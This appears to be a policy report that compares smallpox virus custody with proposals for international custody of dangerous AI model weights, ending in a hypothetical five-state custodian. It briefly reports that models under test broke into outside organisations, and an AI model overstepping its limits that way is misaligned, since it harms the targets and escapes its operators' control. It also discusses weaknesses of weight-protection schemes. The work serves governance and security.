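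Mpox has strengthened the political case for keeping the smallpox virus. Between 2022 and 2024, 128 countries reported nearly 125,000 confirmed cases, and some responded with vaccines and drugs developed for smallpox. However, WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024) shows that Switzerland wanted the board to discuss mpox separately from the destruction of variola. That seems right, since researchers can study mpox with the mpox virus. Trials in 2024 also found that the smallpox drug tecovirimat did not heal mpox patients faster than a placebo.

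Thailand told the same meeting that the stocks should be destroyed, and that until then the states that wanted to keep them should pay for cheap vaccines and drugs for developing countries. Its proposal addresses an imbalance, since every country bears some risk of an escape while the two countries with the virus gain most of the expertise.

### Why the temporary arrangement has lasted

If states fail to agree, the virus stays where it is. This favours the United States and Russia, which hold the remaining stocks and need only prevent a consensus on destroying them. A deadline worked in Italian Somaliland, but the World Health Assembly's deadlines for destroying the smallpox virus did not, partly because both governments wanted extensions.

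The rule for when custody should end is also vague. American officials say the stocks should be destroyed once the world is prepared for an outbreak and no longer needs them for vaccines and drugs, but there is no obvious point at which the world would count as prepared. Governments have perhaps 600 to 700 million doses of vaccine, enough for less than a tenth of the world's population, though health workers would first vaccinate people who had been near a patient. The committee that judges what research is still necessary is independent of the two laboratories but relies on them for much of its evidence.

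Each government also has little reason to destroy its collection alone. If the United States did so, Russia would have the only official one. Caution gives every state a reason to favor keeping the virus, because they can still destroy it next year, whereas a mistaken decision to destroy it would be hard to reverse. The same argument applies every year, so states can keep postponing the decision indefinitely.

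### Forgotten vials and a virus made from DNA

In 2014, staff at a US government laboratory in Maryland found sixteen old vials that were labelled as smallpox or looked as if they might contain it. The CDC tested them and found live virus in six. The vials had been there since the 1950s, so the United States had held a second, undeclared collection for as long as it had been an official custodian, apparently without anyone knowing. WHO inspectors could not have found it because they visit only the two authorised laboratories.

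One of the strains in the vials was previously unknown. After sequencing the virus, the CDC destroyed all the vials in front of WHO witnesses. The witnesses could not rule out that there were more vials in another old storeroom.

In 2018, scientists published an account of making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA without needing a sample of the virus. An expert group had already warned the WHO in 2015 that such technology increased the risk of smallpox returning. Destroying every vial of smallpox virus would therefore no longer guarantee that it was gone for good, because skilled people might be able to make it again.

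The possibility of recreating the virus weakens the arguments both for destroying the samples and for keeping them. Destruction would still remove the risk of an accident with the existing samples, but it could not ensure that the virus was gone for good, as the Assembly intended in the 1990s. Governments also have less reason to keep the samples for later use, since they might be able to recreate the virus. The Russian representative at the 2024 board meeting wanted measures against illegal use of the published genome data, which shows that the problem now extends beyond the stored samples to information about the virus.

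### The six questions

| Power | The American and Russian laboratories | WHO | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possess the virus | Yes, each its own collection | No | Not lawfully, but forgotten samples may exist |
| Block its use | Yes, in their own laboratory | By refusing permission, which it cannot enforce | No |
| Use it | Yes, for approved research | No | Only through the two laboratories |
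| Alter it | Able to, but the rules forbid genetic engineering | No | No |
| Decide on access | They control the freezers | Sets the rules, including those for DNA fragments | Through the Assembly |
| Destroy it | Yes | Can call for it and witness it | Can vote for it |

The WHO has almost no practical ability here, so it supervises the virus while two states act as custodians and also use it. This arrangement solves the problem that worried the American consultants in 1946, because the people guarding the virus are experts who know how dangerous it is. But the careers and budgets of the people who know the most about the virus also depend on keeping it.

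### How close this is to custody of a model

Smallpox is the nearest precedent for custody of AI weights because someone can grow more of the virus from a tiny sample or remake it from its genetic sequence. Inspectors could account for every vial at the two official laboratories and still know little about whether the virus exists elsewhere. An inventory of a model's official copies would likewise omit undeclared copies and equivalent models that someone else has trained.

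An inspection every two years is even less reassuring for model weights than for the smallpox virus, because weights can be copied quickly and without physical risk. Making more virus is slow and takes trained people and a containment laboratory, and a mistake could kill the person doing the work. Recreating the virus from DNA would be harder still.

Dangerous AI models also have more possible makers than smallpox does. No company can earn money by recreating smallpox, and a government that released it might infect its own population. AI companies compete to train models with the same abilities, including finding software flaws, and can sell access to those models. The laboratories that gave up their smallpox samples in the 1970s lost very little, whereas an AI developer might give up its most valuable product when its competitors were a few months from matching it.

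## What proposed international AI bodies would hold

None of the main proposals for international AI bodies describes a custodian that would keep a dangerous model without running it. Four would create organisations that build and run their own models. Others would give states control over AI chips or let inspectors stop a training run. One draft treaty would let an international office collect copies of models, but mostly ones its drafters expect to be harmless. The strongest existing models would stay with the companies that made them.

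### Bodies that would build and run models

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a body that would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". Its members would forbid everyone else to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ calculations. Much like the American consultants of 1946, Hausenloy and colleagues thought that inspecting a finished product would come too late, because a model may become dangerous during training and somebody has to be ready to stop it.

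The consortium's scientists would work in one facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore. They would start with models at the level of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe before attempting anything stronger. The consortium would therefore possess, run and alter its models. Hausenloy and colleagues did not set out how the members would vote, so it is unclear who would decide on a release.

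Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific, although its author calls it tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would follow the example of Intelsat, an organisation that states set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop the AI, and the project would own the resulting models.

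The third plan in this group is for states that cannot build frontier models alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized states pool their chips, researchers and data to train models together at a few core sites. Sophia Hatz, one of its co-authors, also argued for such a partnership after the American order on Mythos.

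The blueprint lets the partnership's founders decide its powers. The partnership could license the models, run them centrally and give members access, or publish the weights, which would leave it with nothing secret to protect. Abecassis and colleagues want quick decisions and independent managers but do not propose a voting rule.

One of their arguments for the partnership is also a reason not to have it hold dangerous models. They write that a single state can easily keep a technology to itself, whereas members with different interests would find it harder to continue withholding one from everybody else. They see this as a benefit because it would spread useful AI, but it could also spread a model that is good at breaking into hospital software.

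### Votes, keys and switches in the Forethought plan

Under the Forethought plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that follow the project's rules. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would not get votes. Votes would depend on shares, so the United States could win any ordinary vote alone.

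Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have about 52%, so it could not make these decisions alone. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition.

The omitted condition would let any four of the nine founders stop a release. Without it, the United States could secure a release over the objections of all eight other founders if it found its missing votes among later buyers, who might include China. It might not even need those votes if non-voting shares do not count towards the total. If companies had bought 22 of the 23 points on offer as such shares, the American 52 would be exactly two-thirds of the remaining 78.

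Encryption would protect the smaller founders better. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and nobody could open them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Even if the United States lawfully won a vote to release a model, four founders could keep it locked.

This protection lasts only until the founders unlock the weights. The project exists to run its models, and half its computing power would be in the United States, so American machines would soon have readable copies in memory. Forethought therefore proposes kill switches for use if the United States seizes the data centres. The leaders of all founding members would have access to the switches, but it is unclear whether one could use them alone. If so, New Zealand, with perhaps 2 per cent of the shares, could shut down the whole project.

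### Bodies that would control computing power

Some plans rely on controlling chips, which are easier to count than copies of weights. A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few sites. The organisation would develop AI there, and states would use that AI for approved purposes on machines the organisation tracks. If a state broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general.

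At first the organisation would resemble the European Coal and Steel Community, which from 1952 regulated coal and steel for six countries through a strong executive that a parliament could dismiss. It could use advanced AI only to make AI safer, strengthen defences and serve a few other temporary purposes, a tighter limit than the other builders would accept. But because defence is an exception, someone would again have to judge what each run was for.

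Member states could also act against the organisation. A minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off its computing sites remotely. The sites would be far from cities so that a state could, as a last resort, attack one with missiles and kill few people. A missile would destroy the chips but not any copy of the weights that someone had already taken away.

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a policy called Plan A, which would leave the models with companies. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Companies make their research public, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and nobody develops superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. A consortium tries to slow the search for better algorithms.

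According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and both know where all existing chips were. In a summary for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and that everyone could check what the others were doing.

Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either government could destroy the other's computing power if it was willing to lose its own in return. Neither would need to possess the other's models or prove that no second copy existed, because a copy is of little use without chips.

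This works better against training a model than against running a finished one. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in China and the G7 group of rich democracies. One per cent of that is about 14,000 chips. Since a model may need only a few chips to run, a thief could probably find enough outside the declared sites.

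Critics also doubt that the deal would hold. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if it broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if the two states had never made it. The threat to destroy computing power is meant to prevent this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A details how the two governments would watch and deter each other but has no decision procedures. Like the 2023 consortium plan, it would therefore leave open who decides whether anyone may run a dangerous model.

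### Bodies that would inspect or halt

An organisation can also block a model's development without owning chips or weights. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee development that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and the network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network would not take models away from developers or run them for its members.

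Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a national version of this in June 2026. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), his proposal would have independent assessors test powerful models for four kinds of danger, including cyberattack and biological weapons, and would let the government block or reverse a release. The government could realistically reverse a release only while the developer alone has the weights.

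The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, wants a much broader halt. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in writing. Governments would have to put any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s in a declared site, but private owners could keep the chips.

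The United States and China would govern the coalition through a council, which could later admit other members. Either country could veto the decisions of the coalition's technical office. The office's head could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible way to let staff act faster than the council can, and a custodian could copy it.

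### What would happen to existing models

The treaty would let companies keep using the models they had already trained. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the proposed limit, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so the treaty's drafters accept that nobody could stop people from using those. The treaty would forbid only retraining that takes more than 10²³ calculations.

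Under the treaty, inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²² calculations. Sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that could go unmonitored, would take about a week to reach that threshold and about ten weeks to reach the retraining limit. Training away a model's safeguards probably takes far less than 10²² calculations, so the treaty would allow it without anyone's approval. Sixteen H100s may also be enough to run a frontier model, so a stolen copy could work on hardware that no inspector had to visit.

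The drafters recognise part of this problem. They write that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. Their framework does not do this, because they want governments to stop before anyone trains such a model. Anthropic announced Mythos about five months after they published the draft, so it may already be too late for that with cyberattack.

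The provision closest to custody covers training runs that the coalition supervises. A government would have to give the technical office copies of the model on request, "including the final trained model". But the office would collect these copies to monitor progress, and the treaty also provides for evaluations, which generally require running the model. The developer would keep its own copy. With a few exceptions for approved uses, these models would also be below a limit that the drafters chose because they did not expect smaller models to be dangerous.

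The earlier proposal to lock models during training has the opposite arrangement, since its oversight body would hold a key but no weights. The Forethought project would come fairly close to custody whenever its weights were locked and unused, though its founders would be paying for a model they could use.

The table applies the six questions to the bodies. Where a plan does not settle an answer, the table leaves it open.

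| Body | Possess weights | Block use | Use | Alter | Decide on release | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Yes, of its own models | Yes, by banning development elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Open | Open |
| Intelsat-style project | Yes, divided among the founders | Four of the nine founders, by refusing to unlock | Yes | Yes, through its contractors | Two-thirds of votes, and perhaps of founders | Open for weights, with kill switches for data centres |
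| Partnership of mid-sized states | Yes | Open | Yes | Yes | Left to the founders | Open |
| US–China coalition against superintelligence | Copies from supervised runs | Can stop training but not the use of existing models | For evaluation | No | No, though it approves supervised training | Members may disable chips |
| Organisation controlling computing power | Yes | Yes, and so can a minority of members | For safety, defence and a few temporary purposes | Yes | Approves what states may use its models for | Members may switch off or attack the sites |
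| Plan A | No, companies do | Through control of chips | No | No | Each government regulates its own companies | The United States and China can destroy each other's computing power |

### Small or wide membership

The main argument for a small body is speed. Forethought expects a few countries to reach agreement sooner than many, and notes that five of the nine founding countries it proposes already share secret intelligence. A project under the United Nations could also stall in the Security Council. The proposal for a US–China treaty adds that later changes are easier when few governments have to consent.

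Leaks are the other concern, because the risk grows with the number of states that have access to the readable weights. If each state had an independent 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with five states and about 33 per cent with twenty.

A wide membership makes a body more legitimate, because a dangerous model could harm people in every country. Forethought admits that its own list of founders is unrepresentative and "unjust to most of the world's population". Leaving states out also carries a practical risk, because they then have less reason to obey the body's rules and more reason to build or steal a model of their own. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore suggest that many countries join the ban on development outside the body, while only a few take part in the most sensitive research. Forethought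 would offer non-members shares in the project and cheap but restricted access to its models in return for their cooperation.

These compromises are possible because voting and access are separate. A custodian could give forty states a vote on release without letting any of their staff read the weights. The risk of leaks is therefore a reason to limit how many people have access, but hardly a reason to limit membership. The argument that a large membership slows decisions is harder to answer, because forty votes take longer to collect than five even if everyone is honest.

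*5 Plan A scenarios* considers a single shared site for AI development, which would be easy to monitor and would have much legitimacy because every country could take part. But disputes would be hard to settle, and the host state would still have physical control of the site, an advantage so valuable that the members might never agree where to put it.

### Whether a body could do without the United States or China

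Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that have withheld dangerous models, are also American. An international custodian could not take over Mythos without the US government's permission, and the order of June 2026 suggests that the government would expect a say in who used the model afterwards.

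Abecassis and colleagues think mid-sized states could produce models worth holding. By their count, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. But the European Union plans to have five gigafactories by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. The developers DeepSeek and Mistral have also come fairly close to the leaders with much less money, and 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States or China.

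Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) gives a much less encouraging estimate, that the gigafactories and France's larger plans will together provide perhaps 2 per cent of the world's computing power once they are running in 2027. Abecassis and colleagues also estimate that the computing cluster for a leading model will cost about $21 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Most of the chips would still come from American companies, so the United States could obstruct the partnership without being a member.

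A body without the two leading powers could therefore still hold a model that its members had trained, or one that a local company wanted to hand over. But such a model would probably be behind the frontier, and the most dangerous ones would be elsewhere.

If a body included the United States but not China, locking up an American model would give defenders time to repair their software but would not keep the capability out of other hands for long. The US–China treaty's drafters estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

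Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China's leaders could fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer having weaker AI of their own to joining an international consortium with stronger AI. The consortium would expose sensitive research, limit military development and weaken the Communist Party's control. These objections apply less to a custodian that took only one finished model and left the rest of a country's research alone.

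The smaller states have some leverage. Forethought lists several threats they could make if the United States refused to share control, including withholding the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. It concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to take them more seriously if they come to believe that AGI is close.

### Replies to the charge of concentrated power

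All these plans except the partnership of mid-sized states would limit AI companies around the world, and some would give a single organisation the most capable AI. The usual defence is that the alternative is worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that without a halt a company would build superintelligence, perhaps with a government's help, and that between one and ten people might then control it. The paper also says that several countries should share the treaty's powers, which should be narrow and transparent. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly compare their consortium with a handful of companies that work in secret and that most countries cannot influence.

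This defence depends on its forecast. A reader who thinks that superintelligence is decades away, or that ordinary regulation could restrain the companies, has much less reason to accept a council of two states with vetoes. The consortium plan also has a gap, because admitting many countries does not by itself give them power over the scientists inside the facility.

Forethought relies more on the members to restrain each other, on the grounds that countries that fear losing power to their partners will insist on checks and that few democratic leaders want to become dictators. It still lists concentration of power among its main worries, and accepts that a single project might be worse in this respect than well-regulated companies. It tries to reassure American readers that "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens". That may be necessary to get the United States to join, but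 it weakens the claim that the other members would restrain the US.

The United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so Abecassis and colleagues can fairly say that their proposed partnership would spread power between states. They also expect it to strengthen its members' armed forces. A country outside the partnership might see it as one more armed bloc with frontier AI, whatever the members think of their own ethical standards.

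The proposed organisation for computing power has the most elaborate safeguards, because a minority of its members could turn it off. But that minority could also stop work that most members considered necessary, such as an urgent repair of hospital software. The proposal allows for a shutdown threshold above 50 per cent as well, which would reduce that risk but make it harder for small states to stop a powerful coalition.

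Plan A spreads power by letting more companies in more countries have frontier models. Someone who appears to be one of Plan A's authors replied to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, accepting that the two governments could begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but asking whether any rival plan could prevent that. The question is reasonable, but spreading a dangerous model this way makes theft more likely, because each additional company with the weights is another place from which someone could steal them.

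## A worked case: five states hold one dangerous model

The following case is hypothetical. A company in one of five medium-sized democracies has trained a model that finds flaws in most software and writes code to exploit them. Its directors think the model is too dangerous to sell, and their government does not want to hold it alone. The five states sign a treaty and set up a small organisation (the custodian) with a site in one of the five (the host state). The custodian promises to keep the model safe and account for it, and never to use it for its own purposes.

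No such body exists, so this section uses a scenario instead of a real case. AI 2040's *Plan A* argues that most AI policy proposals fall apart when somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed, and it tests its own proposal this way. A scenario cannot prove that custody would work, but writing one makes it harder to leave out awkward decisions.

The custodian's job grows in four stages. During sealed storage, the first stage, the custodian keeps the model as an encrypted file and nobody runs it. It then releases the model to an outside operator under a rule. Later it runs the model itself on requests that the members approve one by one, and finally it offers a standing service to hospitals and other users.

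| Decision | Sealed storage | Release to an operator | Approved requests | Standing service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is served | Nobody | Which operator, and when | Each applicant | Everyone on a list, in some order |
| Which safeguards apply | Locks, guards and encryption | Promises in a contract | Limits on tasks, tools and network access | Automatic filters that need constant adjustment |
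| Who sees results | There are none | The operator decides | The applicant, and perhaps others with the same software | Users, under general rules |
| When to update | When to renew the key | The operator decides | Between requests | Continually |
| When to stop | When to destroy the file | Too late after the transfer | After any request | When users can do without it |
| Who has operational control | No single party, but enough members together | The operator | The custodian | The custodian |

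### Sealed storage

The storage site has guards and disks but no AI chips. Somebody still has to run the model once, on the day of deposit, because that is the only way the states can confirm that the file is the model the company says it is. An auditor could run it on the company's machines while all five states watch, then encrypt the same file and record its fingerprint.

The auditor should also record the model's score on a set of hacking tests. Each year the custodian could give the same tests to models that anyone can download. Once those models match the recorded score, the custodian knows, without opening the locked model, that it is no longer exceptional. This partly answers the American consultants of 1946, who would have doubted that mere guards could judge what they were guarding. The recorded score may understate the danger, though, because the software tools that people use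 with a model also improve.

The custodian can prove fairly easily that the file still exists, and nobody has to decrypt it. The auditor divides the encrypted file into blocks and computes a fingerprint from all of them. Later, any member can name some blocks at random, and the custodian must produce them, along with a short calculation linking them to the fingerprint. If 1 per cent of the blocks were missing, the chance of missing the loss in a check of 460 blocks would be about one in a hundred. Disks are cheap, so each of the five states could keep an encrypted copy in case the main site burned down.

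### Splitting the key

The states now have to decide who can open the file. Suppose they want any three of them to be able to open it together, but no two. If they kept the file in a padlocked cupboard, they would need ten locks, and each state would have to carry six keys. Padlocks soon become impractical for larger groups. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir pointed out that a rule requiring any six of eleven scientists would take 462 locks, with 252 keys for each scientist. He then offered a much neater method.

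Shamir's method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, just as two points determine a straight line. The secret key is the height of a parabola at x = 0, and each state receives a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three states can combine their points to work out the curve and read off the key.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. Let the secret be 7. A computer picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 2, which gives the curve

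f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

State 1 receives f(1) = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. State 2 receives f(2) = 21, which leaves 10, and State 3 receives f(3) = 34, which leaves 1. The shares of States 4 and 5 are 7 and 6. To recover the secret, States 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 3, −3 and 1, which are the right multipliers for any parabola at those three positions:

3·1 − 3·10 + 1·1 = −26.

Adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives back 7.

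If only States 1 and 2 cooperate, they get 3·1 − 3·10 = −27, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. The secret is therefore 6 plus whatever State 3 holds, again modulo 11. State 3 could hold any number from 0 to 10, so the secret could also be any of those numbers, and the two states have learned nothing about it. A real key would have about 78 digits, too many to guess.

The computer that creates the shares briefly has the whole key in memory, and so does the machine that later rebuilds it. Shamir imagined a device that rebuilds a company's signing key from three executives' cards, signs a cheque, and then destroys the key. The five states would need to trust their device to destroy its copy too.

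### How many states should have to agree

If there are n shares and any k of them can open the file, any n − k + 1 holders can keep it closed. The table assumes that each of the five states agrees to a request with probability 0.8 and that a thief steals each share with probability 0.1.

| Shares needed | States that can block | Chance that the file opens | Chance that a thief gets enough shares |
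|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Three | 94% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | Two | 74% | 0.05% |
| Five of five | One | 33% | 0.001% |

These figures also assume that the states decide independently and that the thefts are unrelated, which is doubtful. Allies tend to vote together. If all five states kept their shares on the same make of device, and there were a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that exposed every share, the risk of theft would be at least 2 per cent however many shares the treaty required.

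Any group of states large enough to block access can also destroy the model by erasing its shares, provided nobody has kept a readable copy or a spare share. Under the three-of-five rule, if three states erase their shares, nobody can decrypt any copy again. If all five shares are needed, one state can do this alone, and a fire that destroys one share would have the same effect. Three of five therefore looks like the most practical choice, though a state particularly afraid of misuse might insist on four.

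A large state might also ask for two shares. Shamir's method allows this, and his example is a company president who holds three shares and can sign alone. If the large state held two of six shares and any three could open the file, it would need only one partner. Without the large state, three of the other four would have to agree.

The main limit of a split key is that it controls only whether the file can be opened. The three states' shares reconstruct the key whether they want to protect a hospital or attack one. Once a machine has loaded the readable weights, its operators decide what the model does, and they can save a copy that needs no key. The coded locks on American warheads in Europe had a similar limit, since the code made a bomb usable but did not control where the pilot dropped it.

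### Copies that the key does not lock

The company that trained the model had readable copies before the states split the key. It promises to delete them, but nobody can prove that it has. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes the same difficulty in removing a person's data from a trained model. The method leaves an auditable record, but this record covers only one store of data and does not establish that the data is gone from backups, caches, saved stages of training or other copies. Similarly, observers could watch the company's engineers wipe every disk on a list without learning whether an unlisted disk holds a copy. Rewards for employees who report a hidden copy might do more than any technical proof.

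The states would be in a better position if the company had encrypted the weights under their key from the start of training, as proposals for model locking suggest. Then a forgotten backup would be useless without three shares of the key, and nobody would have to find it. But the five states became involved only after the company had noticed the danger, which is probably how most such cases would begin.

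Other developers may also train an equivalent model, much as skilled people might remake the smallpox virus from DNA. In July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations still cited a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The two estimates cover different tasks, so they do not show exactly how fast the gap has closed.

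If the five states locked up the world's best hacking model in January and the lag stayed the same, anyone could download an equally capable model between May and August. Software companies would have about half a year to repair their software, and the states would need to take in a new model every few months to maintain that delay.

### Release to an outside operator

In the fourth month, criminals begin shutting down hospitals in two member states. The custodian has no chips or AI engineers, so the members consider lending the model to a national cybersecurity agency that has both. The treaty has a release rule modelled on the uranium bank's, under which a director applies conditions that the members wrote beforehand. An attack on essential services must be under way, other available models must have failed to find the flaw, and the operator must have passed a security inspection.

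The director must still decide whether other models have really failed and whether last year's inspection is good enough. The larger decision is whether to hand over the weights or only answer the agency's queries. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on whether models reveal personal data, treats weights as impossible to withdraw once shared, even with a single known partner.

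If the agency receives readable weights, the custodian's promise no longer covers that copy. The agency can retrain the model, use it against a foreign government or keep it after the attack is over. It may have signed a contract not to do any of this, and the members could sue if they found out. The custodian has acted as an escrow agent whose one major decision was whether to release the weights, and the agency now has operational control of the copy.

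### What protected hardware can and cannot add

The states could try to keep some control over the model by releasing it only to machines that use confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk, but a normal computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run them. Confidential computing hides the weights from the machine's owner even while the model is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this works on recent AI chips. The hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and the chip releases the keys for the session only after someone elsewhere has checked the signature. The weights, requests and answers then stay protected in the chips' memory and on the connections between chips.

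The five states could use this to release the key only to a machine running software they had all examined. That software might accept only requests that the custodian had signed, and shut down after two weeks. A split key alone controls only whether the model is opened, but this arrangement would also give the states some control over how it is used.

The protection is weakest against whoever controls the building where the machines are kept. Chip makers have accepted less resistance to physical attack in return for speed, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), so users also have to trust the company that houses the machines. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, notes that the system is not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip to probe its connections. Whoever controls the host computer can also stop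 the service at any time.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add that even the best current systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. They want engineers to develop a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores a model, does all its calculations inside and has no general-purpose functions that a thief could exploit. They think it is probably several years from production, and cite estimates of eighteen months to four years for tamper resistance against the most capable states. Several of them work for or own companies that sell AI security services, so they have an interest in more security spending, though their warning that the device is not ready is unlikely to help sell it.

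A related proposal puts a second processor beside each AI chip to check what the chip may do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that would permanently disable the chip if someone tampered with it, and a processor that would accept only updates approved by the parties. But the parties would also have to trust whoever makes the hardware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each design a processor, and the device would lock itself whenever the two processors disagreed.

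Aarne and Petrie also propose taking apart one in every thousand finished devices to look for sabotage. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 63 per cent. If it had tampered with only ten, the chance would be about 1 per cent. Missing even one compromised device is a problem for a custodian, because one may be enough to leak the whole model.

The states could also avoid keeping all the weights in one place. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a model into consecutive pieces, which different participants run, and keeps changing the pieces so that those from different times do not fit together. For example, if one participant holds 4 and the next holds 3, their product is 12. Doubling the first number and halving the second gives 8 and 1.5, and then multiplying the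 first by five and dividing the second by five gives 40 and 0.3. The product is still 12 each time, but a thief who combines the old 8 with the new 0.3 gets 2.4. Long and colleagues do this with large random matrices. Changing the pieces every 30 seconds slowed the model's answers by about 3 per cent, and repairing a mismatched set took at least 60 per cent of the data needed to train the model from scratch.

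They tested only models with about half a billion and one billion weights, and assumed an attacker with a small fraction of the machines. Five states with a fifth of the machines each would be a different situation. As with the split key, the states would have to choose between two arrangements. If each state had one indispensable piece, any of them could stop the model in the middle of an answer. The states could instead duplicate the pieces so that any three could run the model without the other two, but those three would have the whole model between them.

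### Running the model on approved requests

After the hospital attacks, the members regret relying on one state's agency. The custodian buys chips, hires engineers and starts to run the model itself, but only for requests that three members have approved.

A group of hospitals asks the custodian to search its patient-record software for flaws. The custodian's engineers have to decide whether the model may write working attack code to confirm a flaw, whether it may connect to a live hospital system, and how long it should keep looking. Suppose the model finds a serious flaw in a product that hospitals in forty countries use. The manufacturer needs to know about the flaw to repair it. The hospitals want to know at once so they can disconnect their machines, and a member's intelligence service may prefer that nobody else knows. Whichever of them the custodian tells first, some people will know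 how to break into hospitals before others can defend themselves.

At this point the custodian acquires operational control, because it has readable weights, chips and staff in one place and directs what the model does. The treaty may still use the word "custody", and the custodian may scrupulously serve only its members, but it is now deciding how to run a model that can break into hospital computer systems.

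Secure hardware could limit what the staff see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this by the UK institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Anthropic put a model into a protected area of a computer and the institute put in biology questions, and neither could see what the other had supplied. The test itself took less than two hours. It showed that two organisations can jointly govern a run, but it did not show that the method is ready for a dangerous model, because the model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the questions were public too.

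A hospital could keep its software secret from the custodian in the same way, but the custodian would then have trouble checking that the software belonged to the hospital and not to somebody the applicant wanted to attack. The members would have to choose between keeping applicants' software private and knowing what their model was doing.

An operator may also fail to control the model it is running. Leading AI developers found this in July 2026, after models under test had broken into outside organisations. These companies had trained the models and employed far more specialists than a new international body would have. The custodian's engineers could therefore follow every approved request and still cause an attack that no member had approved. Gekker and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who may take disruptive steps, such as disconnecting a system, in an emergency. The custodian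 should probably give this authority to the engineer on duty, since a vote among five governments would take too long.

### A standing service

The searches go well, and requests rise from two a week to two thousand a day. Ministers cannot vote on each one, so they approve general rules and let the staff and automatic filters apply them. The key no longer protects much, because the weights are in the machines' memory day and night.

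The staff now make policy through small technical decisions that might look like administration but together determine who gets protection. Loosening the filter so that it stops turning away hospitals with harmless requests also lets through a few disguised attacks. When there are too few chips, the staff have to decide whether a power company in one member state goes before a hospital in another.

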